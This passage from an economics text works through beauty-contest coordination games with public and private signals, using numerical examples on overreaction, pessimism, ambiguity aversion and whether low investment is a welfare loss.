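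The restriction to a finite range is enough to rule out a second equilibrium. Suppose there were two equilibria, and let M be the largest difference between the actions they prescribe for the same signals. M is finite because the range is finite. A player's forecasts of the average action in the two equilibria differ by at most M, so her best responses differ by at most rM. With r = 0.75, M cannot exceed 0.75M, so M must be zero and the two equilibria are the same.

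Normal signals can take any value, so a finite range of actions also cuts off the linear strategy at both ends. Myatt and Wallace leave the range unlimited and consider only strategies that stay within some fixed distance of a linear one. The linear equilibrium is the only equilibrium in such strategies.

*Radner's Theorem on Teams and Games with a Continuum of Players* (Ui and Yoshizawa, 2013) shows that the existence and uniqueness of equilibrium in this type of game also follow from Roy Radner's 1962 theorem about teams, whose members share one objective but have different information. The theorem applies because players in a beauty contest, although each pursues her own payoff, behave as if they were jointly maximising a single function.

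### Signals that are only partly public

Listeners rarely all understand an announcement in the same way. Myatt and Wallace open their paper with Alan Greenspan's remark that as a central banker he had learned to "mumble with great incoherence". In their model, a signal can contain two kinds of error. The sender may misjudge θ, which misleads all listeners alike, and each listener may misunderstand the sender in her own way.

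Let ρ be the share of a signal's error variance that comes from the sender. Myatt and Wallace find that the weight on each signal is proportional to its precision divided by 1 − rρ. With one fully public signal (ρ = 1) and one fully private signal (ρ = 0), the formula gives Morris and Shin's weights. If the public signal in the running example keeps its precision of 1 but half of its error variance comes from misunderstanding, its weight falls from 0.8 to about 0.62. The weight falls because players learn less from the signal about what others will do, although they learn as much about θ as before.

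Overreaction therefore depends on how ρ differs across signals. If all signals have the same ρ, the factor 1/(1 − rρ) cancels and players weight the signals as they would in a plain forecast, however much they care about coordination.

### When players want to differ

With strategic substitutes, where r is negative, players put less weight on the public signal than they would in a plain forecast. For r = −0.5 and both precisions equal to 1, the formula gives a weight of 0.4. The player who sees y = 12 and x = 9 expects an average action of 11.1. She wants to move away from that average, so she plays 10.2, below her forecast of 10.5.

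Morris and Shin trace this case to Radner's work on teams. In his example, two people each try to match θ, and they suffer an extra loss when their errors have the same sign. An error in a public signal pushes both of them in the same direction, so they do better by relying more on their separate private signals. The same reasoning applies to firms choosing how much to produce. If they all expand in response to the same optimistic forecast, the price falls, so each firm gives that forecast less weight.

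The errors in the group shift accordingly. At r = −0.5, volatility falls from 0.25 to 0.16 and dispersion rises from 0.25 to 0.36.

### Adding the shared bias

As the previous section showed, a shared bias m lowers every action by m/(1 − r) and leaves the weights on the signals unchanged. The equilibrium action is therefore

a = [αy + β(1 − r)x]/[α + β(1 − r)] − m/(1 − r)

The table shows the average action in the running example for three values of the public signal when θ = 10 and private signals average 10.

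| Public signal y | Average forecast of θ | Average action without bias | Average action with bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9.5 | 9.2 | 8.4 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.2 |
| 11 | 10.5 | 10.8 | 10.0 |

When y = 11, the average action with the bias is exactly θ. The players' shared downward bias cancels the effect of the high public signal, including their overreaction to it, so an observer who looked only at this outcome would find nothing wrong. When y = 9, the average action falls 1.6 short of θ. The bias accounts for 0.8 of the shortfall, forecasts pulled down by the low public signal for 0.5, and overreaction to the signal for the remaining 0.3.

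Repeated observation can separate the two effects, because errors in the public signal average out over time and the bias does not. Bergemann and Morris show that the mean action does not depend on what players know about θ. Their best response includes a constant, which here is −m. If players' forecasts are right on average, averaging the best response over many occasions gives

mean of ā = (1 − r) × mean of θ + r × mean of ā − m

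This is the equation for a known θ, with means in place of single values. If θ has a mean of 10, the average action has a mean of 9.2, however precise the players' signals are and whether they are public or private. *The Collective Wisdom of Beauty Contests* contains a related result for experts with quadratic preferences and no bias. Their collective estimate is unbiased in every equilibrium, whatever private signals they receive.

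If players' forecasts are right on average, a shortfall that persists over many occasions is therefore not due to overreaction. But we can infer only m/(1 − r) from the average shortfall, not the bias m and r separately. For example, an average shortfall of 0.8 could come from a bias of 0.2 with r = 0.75 or a bias of 0.4 with r = 0.5.

### Prices on separate islands

The best response of the beauty contest also appears in models where nobody is trying to coordinate. Edmund Phelps and Robert Lucas developed one such model in the early 1970s to explain how changes in the money supply affect output. The people in their economy live on many islands. They see the price on their own island but not the prices elsewhere, and they are uncertain about the money supply, θ.

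In Morris and Shin's version, supply on an island is b times the amount by which the local price exceeds the expected average price across islands. Demand is c times the amount by which the expected money supply exceeds the local price. Setting supply equal to demand gives

local price = (1 − r)E(θ) + rE(average price), with r = b/(b + c)

If b = 3 and c = 1, then r = 0.75 and the equilibrium weights are the same as in the running example. When a public estimate of the money supply is too high by 1, prices rise by 0.8 on average, but forecasts of the money supply rise by only 0.5.

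Myatt and Wallace use this model to show how overreaction affects output. If people on an island see a public estimate of 12 and a private one of 9, they expect a money supply of 10.5 and an average price of 11.7, and the local price is 11.4. Demand is then 10.5 − 11.4 = −0.9, which equals supply, 3 × (11.4 − 11.7). Quantities are in logarithms and zero is the normal level, so the island's output is below normal. Output would be normal if the local price equalled the expected money supply, as happens when all signals are equally public.

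### Prices of assets over time

Allen and colleagues find excess weight on public information in a financial market. A single asset is traded at several dates and then pays θ. Traders live for two periods, buying when young and selling when old, so they care about the next price rather than about θ. They all know the prior mean of θ, which serves as y, and each has a private signal. The asset's supply is random, so prices don't fully reveal θ.

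At the last trading date, the price is the average forecast of θ plus an effect of the random supply. The price one date earlier depends in the same way on the average forecast of the last price, and the pattern repeats back to the first date. With three trading dates, the first price therefore reflects an average forecast of an average forecast of an average forecast of θ. Traders have no explicit motive to coordinate, but because their horizons are short, today's price depends on what they expect later traders to believe.

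Suppose y = 12, θ = 10 and both precisions are 1. If traders are extremely risk-averse, they trade so cautiously that almost nothing about θ can be learned from prices. Averaged over the random supply, the three prices are then close to 11.75, 11.5 and 11, although the average forecast of θ is about 11 at every date. The weights on y are 0.875, 0.75 and 0.5. They differ from the 0.8 in the running example because each price reflects a single order of belief, whereas a player in the beauty contest combines all orders.

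Allen and colleagues prove that the two main features remain when traders are less averse to risk and also learn from prices. At every date before the last, the price is on average further from θ than the average forecast is, and it approaches θ in small steps. They compare this slow adjustment with the momentum that empirical studies have found in asset prices over roughly one to twelve months. If public information is optimistic, the price can be high even though many traders have private information that the asset is worth less. Traders who see the gap do not close it, because they must sell before the asset pays out and their own signals are imprecise.

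The result depends on short horizons. Allen and colleagues also solve a two-date version in which the same traders stay until the end. When the random supply is very noisy, the expected price in the example is 11 at both dates, the same as the average forecast, so the excess weight on y disappears. With short-lived traders, the expected price would be 11.5 at the first date and 11 at the second. Real markets probably lie between these cases, since some investors need their money before an asset has paid out. The model has no sudden collapse, so it explains how prices can stay away from fundamentals better than it explains a bubble that grows quickly and bursts.

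## Biased beliefs as a source of low investment

Biased beliefs can also bring the average action below θ, even when payoffs contain no bias. When m is zero, players again want only to be close to θ and to the average action.

### Errors in the signals

As the previous section showed, if the public signal in the running example is 1 too low and nobody suspects the error, the average action falls by 0.8, compared with 0.5 without a coordination motive. If all the private signals are 1 too low instead, the average action falls by 0.2, again compared with 0.5 without the motive.

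Coordination therefore makes a group more vulnerable to errors in public information and less vulnerable to errors shared across everyone's private information. At r = 0.9, the average action falls by 0.91 if the public signal is 1 too low, and by 0.09 if all the private signals are. If both kinds of signal are 1 too low, the average action falls by exactly 1 at any r, because the weights on them add up to 1.

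If it is common knowledge that the public signal is 1 too low, players add 1 to it and the error does no harm. Most of the harm remains if every player notices the error but believes that the others take the signal at face value. Each player then forecasts θ correctly but expects the others' actions to be 0.8 too low, so she lowers her own by 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. The average action is 9.4, and the shortfall is only a quarter smaller than if nobody had noticed the error.

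### Pessimism about other people

A shortfall can arise even if every signal is unbiased. Suppose each player trusts her own private signal but thinks that everyone else's signals understate ξ. They all know that they hold these views and "agree to disagree". The shortfall follows in five steps.

1. Let every player choose a = wy + (1 − w)x − s, where s is the reduction that pessimism causes.
2. A player believes that the others' private signals average θ − ξ. She therefore expects ā to be wy + (1 − w)[E(θ) − ξ] − s.
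3. She gives this expectation a weight of r, so her best response is lower by r(1 − w)ξ + rs than it would be without pessimism.
4. In equilibrium her reduction equals everyone else's, so s = r(1 − w)ξ + rs, which gives s = r(1 − w)ξ/(1 − r).
5. The equilibrium weight on the private signal, 1 − w, is β(1 − r)/[α + β(1 − r)]. Substituting it gives

s = rβξ/[α + β(1 − r)]

In the running example, the shortfall is 0.6ξ, although forecasts of θ are right on average. With ξ = 1, a player who thought she alone was pessimistic would lower her action by 0.15. The multiplier of 4 raises this to 0.6.

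The players' mistake is in their beliefs about each other's beliefs. When ξ = 1, a player expects the average forecast of θ to be 0.5 lower than she would without pessimism. She expects the average forecast of that average to be 0.75 lower, because she thinks the others also underestimate each other's signals. At the next level, her expectation is 0.875 lower.

The table shows the shortfall for ξ = 1.

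| Precision of the signals | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 4, β = 1 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| α = 1, β = 1 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| α = 1, β = 4 | 0.67 | 1.50 | 2.57 |
| α = 1, β without limit | 1 | 3 | 9 |

More precise private signals increase the shortfall. Players rely more on their private signals when they think those signals are more precise, and each player believes that this reliance lowers the others' actions. A precise public signal reduces the shortfall because nobody disputes it. The public signal also keeps the shortfall finite as r approaches 1, with a limit of βξ/α, whereas the shortfall from a private cost does not stay finite.

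### Confidence and sentiment

*Quantifying Confidence* (Angeletos, Collard and Dellas, 2018) builds this kind of pessimism into a business-cycle model. The model has many islands, each with a firm and a household. Firms hire workers before they know how much the other islands will produce, and demand for an island's product depends on total output. A firm that expects little activity elsewhere therefore hires fewer people. Each island sees a signal of productivity and believes that the signals on all other islands are off by ξ. In the paper's terminology, a change in ξ is a change in confidence.

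In the simplest version, employment on an island is the expected value of χA + ωN, where A is productivity, N is average employment and ω corresponds to r. The effect of ξ on employment is ω/(1 − ω) times that of productivity. This matches the last row of the table because signals in this version are so precise that islands act as if they knew productivity exactly. With ω = 0.75, a fall of 1 in ξ lowers employment three times as much as a fall of 1 in productivity, even though the fall in ξ doesn't change anyone's beliefs about productivity.

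In the larger models that Angeletos and colleagues estimate on US data, shocks to confidence account for about half of the volatility in output, hours worked, investment and consumption, whether prices are flexible or sticky. The support for the mechanism is indirect, though, since ξ has no clear counterpart in the data. The University of Michigan's index of consumer sentiment moves before the main economic quantities and is nearly unrelated to productivity. But Angeletos and colleagues acknowledge that some other fundamental could be driving the index.

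Pessimism about others can matter even more when players choose only whether to invest. *Investor Sentiments* (Izmalkov and Yildiz, 2010) ties sentiment to the probability q that a player assigns to another player being more optimistic than she is. In Morris and Shin's game, investing pays θ − 1 plus the share of players who invest. A player whose signal is at the cutoff for investing expects a share q of the others to be above it, so she is indifferent when her signal equals 1 − q. If q is one half, the cutoff is 0.5, as in the original game. If players think that only 30 per cent of the others are more optimistic than they are, the cutoff rises to 0.7.

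The cutoff depends on q no matter how little noise the signals contain, and Izmalkov and Yildiz stress that sentiments have strong effects even as uncertainty vanishes. When signals are very precise, a tiny ξ is enough to push q down to 0.3, but in the beauty contest with r = 0.75, the same ξ lowers actions by at most 3ξ.

Experiments with yes-or-no games suggest that such pessimism exists but varies. Szkup and Trevino found that participants were too pessimistic about others' actions when signals were imprecise and too optimistic when signals were precise. The formula for s may therefore be wrong to hold ξ fixed as precision changes. In an experiment by Cornand and coauthors, most participants tended to be pessimistic when actions were strategic complements and optimistic when they were substitutes.

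### Caution when probabilities are uncertain

So far, players have held definite but wrong beliefs. People may also be unsure which probabilities to use. An investor might know that one project succeeds half the time, but know only that another's chance of success lies between 30 and 70 per cent. Economists call the second situation *ambiguity*. An *ambiguity-averse* investor prefers the first project even if her best guess for the second is also one half.

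Huo, Pedroni and Pei (2024), in *Bias and Sensitivity under Ambiguity*, study the effects of ambiguity aversion when people have different information. In equilibrium, players behave as if they were Bayesian forecasters of θ, except that their forecasts have a pessimistic bias and respond more strongly to signals. This equivalence also holds when information arrives over time and when players respond to each other.

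Pei (2024), in *Pessimism, Disagreement, and Economic Fluctuations*, applies the same ideas in a business-cycle model and explains where the two changes come from. Each player considers many probability models, calculates her expected payoff V under each, and averages a concave function of these payoffs, which gives more weight to the models in which she does badly. This is the *smooth model* of ambiguity developed by Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji. Players who use it act as if the fundamental were weaker and more volatile than they would otherwise think.

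A version of the running example produces both changes. In it, y is the centre of a shared starting belief about θ, with variance 1/α = 1. Half of this variance is ordinary risk, and half is doubt about where the centre really is. Every player's payoff includes an extra term, 2cθ, because investors usually gain from a strong economy whatever they do. This term does not depend on a, so it would not change the action of a player who was indifferent to ambiguity. The concave function is −exp(−λV), where λ measures ambiguity aversion, and each player chooses a rule for using her signals before she sees them.

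The best rule is then the one she would choose if she multiplied the probability of each possible centre by exp(−λV), which gives more weight to two kinds of centre.

- Low centres gain weight because V includes 2cθ. The centre she acts on is lower than y by 2λc times the variance of her doubt about it.
- Centres far from y gain weight in both directions, because her action tends to miss θ by more when the centre is far away. She therefore acts as if the starting belief were less precise, and relies more on her private signal.

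With λ = 3 and c = 1/3, the centre moves down by 2 × 3 × 1/3 × 0.5 = 1. The table compares the results with and without a coordination motive. The last column assumes that y = θ and that private signals average θ.

| | Weight on y | Weight on x | Shortfall below θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0, no ambiguity aversion | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| r = 0, ambiguity aversion | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| r = 0.75, no ambiguity aversion | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
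| r = 0.75, ambiguity aversion | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Players are equally pessimistic about the centre in both games, but coordination nearly doubles the shortfall in investment. Everyone has the same starting belief, so players who want their actions to be close to each other's give more weight to that belief and its pessimism. Huo and Pedroni's lone forecaster still reproduces the equilibrium if her starting belief is centred at y − 1 with a variance of about 1.36.

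If c were zero, players would have no more reason to fear a low θ than a high one. They would still rely more on their private signals, but the average action would not be biased. Pessimism in this model means giving more weight to outcomes that would hurt them, so people who dislike high inflation would overestimate it.

Players can also face ambiguity about what others will do. *Strategic Ambiguity in Global Games* (Ui, 2024) gives an example in which players can invest or stay out. Staying out pays 0, while investing pays 2 if the project succeeds and −1 if it fails. The project succeeds only if conditions are good and more than two thirds of the players invest. Conditions are good with probability one half. Each player receives a signal that is correct with probability p. She knows only that p lies between one half and 1, and she judges investing by the worst case.

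A player with a bad signal fears that the signal is exact, in which case the project is sure to fail, so she stays out. A player with a good signal fears that signals are worthless. If they are, half of the other players have bad signals and stay out. That is too many for the project to succeed, so she stays out too. In the only equilibrium, nobody invests. If the players *knew* that signals were worthless, there would be two equilibria, and in one of them everybody would invest.

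Ui shows that ambiguity of this kind makes players more likely to choose the safe action, the one with a constant payoff. In Ui's example, ambiguity lowers investment because staying out is safe. Ambiguous news can also trigger a debt crisis, because a lender's safe action is to stop lending, but it makes a currency attack less likely, because a speculator's safe action is not to attack.

### What surveys show

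Huo and colleagues test their result on inflation forecasts by households with different incomes. They measure the bias and persistence of each group's forecasts, where persistence is how strongly forecasts carry over from one period to the next. Ambiguity aversion helps explain how bias and persistence vary together across incomes. This is a harder test than explaining bias alone, because the same ambiguity that makes forecasts pessimistic must also change how households respond to news.

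Other surveys show the same bias. *Essays in consumer heterogeneity and expectations* combines data from the Michigan survey, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and the European Central Bank, and finds a common pessimism factor that falls steadily as income rises. Lower-income households overpredict both inflation and unemployment. Pessimism also changes when a person's income changes, so the link with income does not just reflect lasting differences between richer and poorer people. In *Ambiguity Aversion and Heterogeneity in Households' Beliefs*, Michelacci and Paciello find that British households who wish for lower inflation and lower interest rates expect higher inflation, as the theory predicts.

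Taubinsky, Butera and Saccarola offer a competing explanation for the pattern. They find that people's inflation forecasts are related to recent changes in their household income, and that their estimates of *past* inflation are biased in a similar way. They argue that bad events at home, including health problems, bring bad memories to mind, which make forecasts pessimistic. Ambiguity about the future does not by itself explain why people misremember the past, so some of the bias in household forecasts probably has another cause.

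Pei measures pessimism by how far American households' unemployment forecasts exceed professionals' forecasts, and disagreement by how widely the households' forecasts vary. Both rose in recessions between 1985 and 2017. A single statistical shock, chosen to explain as much of the variation in both as possible, accounts for about 70 per cent of the business-cycle variation in pessimism, 60 per cent of that in disagreement and 40 per cent of that in output and investment. It explains less than 5 per cent of the variation in productivity or inflation.

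Ambiguity can explain why disagreement rises along with pessimism. In the running example, ambiguity raises the weight on private signals from 0.20 to 0.25, so the dispersion of actions rises from 0.04 to about 0.064. Pessimism about others' signals lowers the average action but leaves dispersion at 0.04. Pei presents the rise in disagreement as the main advantage of his account over the confidence shock, which has similar effects on output.

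Professionals may be ambiguity-averse too. In *Heterogeneous overreaction in expectation formation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) study how analysts revise their earnings forecasts when a company's managers issue guidance. They use ambiguity aversion to explain why the analysts' overreaction is asymmetric.

### Would players learn?

Players who face the same situation many times may discover that their beliefs are wrong. Suppose they learn θ and ā after every round, and the bias stays the same while θ and the noise change. The table shows a round in which θ = 10, r = 0.75 and the signals are accurate except for the stated error. Each bias has size 1, which for ambiguity means the centre of the starting belief moves down by 1.

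| Source of the bias | Average action | Average forecast of θ | Average forecast of ā | What would reveal the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public signal too low | 9.2 | 9.5 | 9.1 | Comparing y with θ |
| Private signals too low | 9.8 | 9.5 | 9.9 | Comparing x with θ |
| Pessimism about others' signals | 9.4 | 10 | 9.2 | Comparing forecasts of ā with ā |
| Ambiguity aversion | 9.25 | 9.58 | 9.15 | Learning where θ lies relative to y |

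A constant error in either kind of signal would not lower investment for long, because each player can compare her past signals with the values of θ that followed. With a precision of 1, the average error over 16 rounds has a standard error of 0.25, so players would easily detect a bias of 1 and correct for it. An error that occurs only once is part of the noise. Players can't learn to expect it, so it can lower investment that year, but it can't cause a lasting shortfall.

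A player could observe θ any number of times without correcting her pessimism about others, because her forecasts of θ are already right on average. She can detect the error from the average action, ā. In a very large group, ā depends only on y and θ, so once she learns that both were 10, she can calculate that ā should have been 9.2, when it was actually 9.4. After one round, she knows that she has misjudged the others, but she cannot tell whether their signals are better than she thought or whether they are less pessimistic.

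A less careful player might draw the opposite conclusion. She expected the average action to be 0.8 below θ, and it was 0.6 below. The actual shortfall is always r times the expected one, so her pessimism seems almost fully justified when coordination matters a great deal.

Angeletos and colleagues accept that their islands "fail to learn from their past mistakes". They argue that this assumption is a convenient stand-in for confusion among rational people, and they prove this for their simplest model. In the alternative version, islands trade in random pairs and do not know how productive their next partner will be. Their signals about the partner share a common error, which makes them all too optimistic or too pessimistic at once. Total output behaves as in the original model, except that the waves of pessimism must fade as islands learn, and their size cannot exceed a limit set by how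 uncertain islands are about their partners.

In the beauty contest, forecasts that are right on average cause no lasting shortfall in investment, so this kind of rational confusion can explain a slump but not permanently low investment.

In some models, people disagree for reasons other than a failure to learn. In Banerjee, Davis and Gondhi's *Motivated Beliefs in Coordination Games* (2022), wishful thinking shapes how players interpret information, and initially identical players can disagree about what a public signal means. Such beliefs may be hard to correct, but they can lead to underreaction as well as overreaction, so they do not specifically predict low investment. *Private Sunspots and Idiosyncratic Investor Sentiment* shows that rational investors with the same information about fundamentals can differ in optimism because their expectations of each other are self-fulfilling. This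 requires multiple equilibria, but the beauty contest has only one when r is below 1.

Observation reduces ambiguity, though it need not change players' aversion to it. In the worked example, players who learn θ can see how far it tends to lie from y. The downward shift in the centre starts at 1 and falls to 0.5 after one round, 0.2 after four and 0.1 after nine. Players' extra sensitivity to private signals also fades. This pessimism can last if conditions change so often that past rounds are a poor guide to the next one.

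Many households still predict too much inflation after decades of observing it. This may be partly because conditions change and partly because people have an inaccurate picture of past inflation. In the study by Taubinsky and colleagues, people misjudged past inflation as well as future inflation.

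## When low investment is a loss to society

Players who underinvest because they misjudge each other lower their own payoffs. In the previous section, everyone chose 9.4 when θ was 10 because they were pessimistic about other people's signals. Each player's payoff was then −0.25 × 0.6² = −0.09, whereas all of them would have received zero at 10. A shortfall caused by the payoffs themselves is harder to judge, because players may have good reason to stay below θ. Whether the group loses depends on how far its actions are from the first best, the common action a planner would choose if she knew θ, which is not always θ itself.

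### Three payoffs with the same behaviour

In the running example, a low target, a private cost and a wish to undercut the average all lead everyone to choose 9.2. The planner adds up the players' payoffs, which are simpler when everyone chooses the same action a because nobody differs from the average.

| What players want | Payoff when everyone plays a | First best | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
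| A target b = 0.8 below θ | −(1 − r)(a − θ + b)² | θ − b = 9.2 | 9.2 |
| To save a private cost, m = 0.2 | −(1 − r)(a − θ)² − 2ma | θ − m/(1 − r) = 9.2 | 9.2 |
| To be d ≈ 0.27 below the average | −(1 − r)(a − θ)² − rd² | θ = 10 | 9.2 |

With a low target or a private cost, the equilibrium is the first best, even though the multiplier makes the shortfall from a private cost four times as large as m. A player who cuts back alone moves away from both θ and the others, so she incurs two penalties. When everyone cuts back together, only the distance from θ adds a penalty, so the group should cut back further than a lone player would. At 9.2, a further small cut saves 2m = 0.4 per unit of action and raises the penalty by 2 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.4 per unit, so cutting further brings no gain.

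The wish to undercut leads to a different verdict. Players can't all be below the average, so each of them loses rd², about 0.05, whatever common action they choose. They could still avoid the distance from θ. The shortfall is rd/(1 − r), and the penalty on its square has weight 1 − r, so the avoidable loss is

(1 − r) × [rd/(1 − r)]² = r²d²/(1 − r)

In the example, the loss is 0.16 per player. It arises because players choose their actions without considering how a higher action would benefit others. At the equilibrium, a rise in the average action would increase each player's payoff at a rate of 2rd = 0.4 per unit.

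Suppose an authority made everyone play 10 instead of 9.2. Each player would lose 0.16 if she had a low target or a private cost, and gain 0.16 if she wanted to undercut the others. All three groups behave the same way beforehand, so we cannot tell from their behaviour alone whether the shortfall is a loss. Boucher, Rendall and colleagues, in *Toward a General Theory of Peer Effects*, reach a similar conclusion about a standard model of social influence, in which each person's behaviour depends linearly on the average behaviour of her peers. They derive the model from spillovers and, separately, from a wish to conform, and the two versions have very different policy implications.

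The favourable verdicts depend on two conditions. One is that the private cost is also a cost to society. If it is a fee, and the authority that collects it returns it to the players in equal shares, the group as a whole pays nothing. The first best is then 10, and each player is 0.16 worse off at the equilibrium of 9.2 than at the first best.

Players must also respond to the same average. In a large group where they do, the equilibrium is optimal even if their targets differ, because a small change in the average helps the players on one side of it as much as it hurts those on the other. In a network these effects need not cancel, and Ushchev and Zenou find that equilibria among people who conform to their neighbours are usually inefficient. In the earlier star of three players with r = 0.75, if the central player's target is 0.8 below θ, she falls short of θ by 0.46 in equilibrium and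 the other two by 0.34 each. A planner maximising the sum of their payoffs would choose shortfalls of 0.30 for her and 0.25 for each of the others. The central player ignores how her low action pulls the other two, who try to match her, away from their own targets.

### Whose payoffs count

A planner who cares only about squared distance from θ counts all three shortfalls as losses. If everyone plays 9.2, the loss by her measure is 0.8² = 0.64 per player, whatever the players want.

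It can be reasonable to judge welfare only by how close actions are to θ. In Hagenbach and Koessler's example of a firm, division managers may lean towards low actions because they dislike effort. Owners who care only about how well actions suit the market would not count that dislike as a reason for low investment. Morris and Shin also use squared distance from θ for the island economy, where θ is the money supply and the actions are prices. That economy has no natural measure of welfare, and they concede that the general price level matters little if people care only about relative prices. It may matter more if prices help people forecast financial conditions.

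The choice of planner can even reverse the direction of the error. Angeletos and Pavan analyse two models in which firms choose output before they know how strong demand will be. One simple example represents both. The price is θ − 0.5ā, where θ is now the strength of demand, and producing output a costs a²/2. If θ = 15 and everyone knows it, each firm produces 10.

| Output of every firm | Price | Profit per firm | Gain to consumers | Total |
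|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| 7.5 | 11.25 | 56.25 | about 14 | about 70 |

A planner who counts only profits wants every firm to cut output to 7.5, as a cartel would. If she also counts consumers, the first-best output is 10. Low output is then a loss to society, even though the firms would prefer it.

### Matching the fundamental and still underinvesting

Investment with spillovers is the opposite case, in which players reach θ but the group still loses. Angeletos and Pavan analyze it in *Transparency of Information and Coordination in Economies with Investment Complementarities*, using the investor from the start of the first section. Each unit of investment earns (1 − s)θ + sā, where s is her coordination motive, and investing a costs a²/2. If all investors know θ, they all invest θ.

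The planner finds the first best in three steps.

1. If everyone invests a, profit per investor is (1 − s)θa + sa² − a²/2.
2. A small increase in a changes this profit at the rate (1 − s)θ + 2sa − a.
3. Setting the rate to zero gives a = (1 − s)θ/(1 − 2s).

The second step contains 2sa, where a single investor counts only sā, because the planner counts both the return an investor receives from other people's investment and the return her investment gives them. With s = 0.25, the first best is 1.5θ. The table compares the equilibrium with the first best at θ = 10.

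| | Everyone invests 10 | Everyone invests 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Return per unit | 10 | 11.25 |
| Total return | 100 | 168.75 |
| Cost | 50 | 112.5 |
| Profit | 50 | 56.25 |

No investor would move towards 15 on her own, because she would earn 37.5 instead of 50 if she invested 15 while the others stayed at 10. If all the others invested 15, her best choice would be 11.25, which would earn her about 63.3 while the others bore most of the cost of the high return.

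Adding a real private cost of 0.2 per unit of investment changes the result only slightly. The equilibrium falls from 10 to about 9.73, but the first best falls further, from 15 to 14.6, because investment is now less worthwhile for society too. The shortfall below θ grows by 0.27, while the shortfall below the planner's optimum shrinks from 5 to about 4.87. An observer who measured underinvestment by the distance from θ would miss nearly all of it and wrongly attribute the rest to the new cost.

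*Investment Subsidies with Spillovers and Endogenous Private Information* (Colombo, Femminis and Pavan, 2025) finds the same kind of market failure where firms face a yes-or-no choice. Each firm decides whether to adopt a new technology, and the technology makes a firm more productive when more of the others have adopted it. There is no market in which firms can charge each other for this benefit, so without government intervention they do not use their information about the technology in the way that would be best for society.

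### Gaps that stay constant and gaps that change

The efficiency gap is the first-best action minus the equilibrium action when θ is known. For players who want to undercut the average, the gap is rd/(1 − r), or 0.8 in the example, regardless of θ. With investment spillovers, the gap is sθ/(1 − 2s), or half of θ when s = 0.25. If θ rises from 10 to 20, this gap doubles from 5 to 10, so the group misses the largest gains when conditions are best.

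Gaps can also move in the other direction. Angeletos and Pavan give an example with two fundamentals and no coordination motive. The private return to investment is θ₁ + θ₂, but the social return is θ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂, because part of the effect of θ₂ comes from a distortion, such as a change in firms' markups. Let θ₁ = 10 and λ = 0.6. In a slump, when θ₂ is −2, players invest 8, which is less than the first best of 9.2. In a boom, when θ₂ is +2, they invest 12, which is more than the first best of 10.8.

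Angeletos and Pavan measure these patterns by how much the gap grows when a change in the fundamental raises the equilibrium action by 1. This number is 0 for the undercutting players, 0.5 for the spillovers, and −0.6 for changes in θ₂.

The difference matters once players are unsure about θ, because their mistakes may be correlated with the gap between their investment and the first best. Suppose θ is equally likely to be 8 or 12, and players with weak evidence invest 9 in the bad state and 11 in the good one. With spillovers of s = 0.25, the first best is 12 in the bad state and 18 in the good one. Their caution narrows the gap from 4 to 3 in the bad state but widens it from 6 to 7 in the good state. The planner's loss is a quarter of the squared gap, so her average loss rises from 6.5 to 7.25. If the gap had been 5 in both states, the same caution would have raised her average loss only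 from 6.25 to 6.5. If the gap is smaller in the good state than in the bad one, caution can even bring players closer to the first best on average, so better information may not help.

When the gap is constant, mistakes that average out to zero add the same loss whatever its size, so the planner can judge the level of investment and the use of signals separately. *Socially Optimal Coordination* (Angeletos and Pavan, 2006) notes that its results about signals therefore carry over to economies where output is too low by the same amount throughout the business cycle.

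### The best use of signals that players cannot pool

With many players, the average of the private signals would reveal θ, and a planner who could collect them would announce the first best. Comparing the equilibrium with that outcome would combine two losses, one from the players' ignorance and one from the way they use what they know.

Angeletos and Pavan isolate the second loss by imagining a planner who can tell players how to respond to their own signals but cannot pass information between them. A team that agreed, before any signals arrived, on a rule to maximise its average payoff would face the same problem as this planner.

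The best rule depends on how much the planner dislikes volatility and dispersion. The derivation below assumes that the first best is θ, or θ plus a constant.

1. Every player puts weight w on the public signal and 1 − w on her private signal.
2. Volatility is then w²/α and dispersion is (1 − w)²/β.
3. Let the planner lose v for each unit of volatility and δ for each unit of dispersion. Her total loss is vw²/α + δ(1 − w)²/β.
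4. The loss is smallest when vw/α = δ(1 − w)/β.
5. Solving for w gives α/[α + β(v/δ)].

In equilibrium, players use the weight α/[α + β(1 − r)]. The two weights are equal if 1 − r = v/δ. The coordination motive that the planner would want players to have, the *optimal degree of coordination*, is therefore

r* = 1 − v/δ

If volatility and dispersion are equally harmful, r* is zero and players should weight their signals as they would in a plain forecast. If dispersion does more harm, r* is positive, because a heavier weight on the public signal keeps players' actions closer together. Angeletos and Pavan prove that no rule, linear or not, does better than the one given by r*. Players give the public signal more weight than is best for society only when r is above r*. When r is below r*, they give it too little weight, even if that weight is higher than in a plain forecast.

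Morris and Shin consider the extreme case of a planner who cares only about how close the *average* action is to θ, and not about dispersion. With n players, she wants the weight on private signals to be nβ/(α + nβ). This weight is 0.91 for ten players when both precisions equal 1, and it approaches 1 as the group grows because private errors cancel out. Morris and Shin call this example simplistic, since real private signals often draw on the same underlying information and share some errors.

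### Why the same overreaction can be wasteful or efficient

Players in the running example put a weight of 0.8 on the public signal both when they lose from any distance between their action and the average and when, as in Morris and Shin's game, they lose only from relative distance. But noise causes a different total loss in each case.

| Weight on y | Volatility | Dispersion | Loss if all distance from the average counts | Loss in Morris and Shin's game |
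|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, as in a plain forecast | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.3125 | 0.125 |
| 0.8, the equilibrium | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.17 |

If all distance from the average counts as a social loss, the planner loses 1 − r for each unit of volatility and 1 for each unit of dispersion. Hence r* = r, and the equilibrium weight of 0.8 is optimal. Players who switched to plain forecasts would each be worse off by about 0.11. In Morris and Shin's game, the planner loses 1 − r for each unit of volatility or dispersion, so r* = 0. The overreaction there comes from players competing to be closest to the average, which doesn't benefit the group.

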